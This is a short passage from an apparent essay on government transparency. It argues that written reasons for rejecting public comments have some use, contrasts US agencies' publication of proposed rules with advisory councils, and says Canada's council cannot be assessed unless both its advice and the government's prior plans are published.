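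The duty still has some use. Some of the rejected comments were probably wrong, and a written reason gives a court or a legislator something to challenge. American agencies also publish a proposed rule before they ask for comments, so anyone can compare it with the final one. Most advisory councils don't allow such a comparison. Nobody will be able to make one for Canada's council unless the government publishes both the council's advice and what it had planned to do before receiving it.
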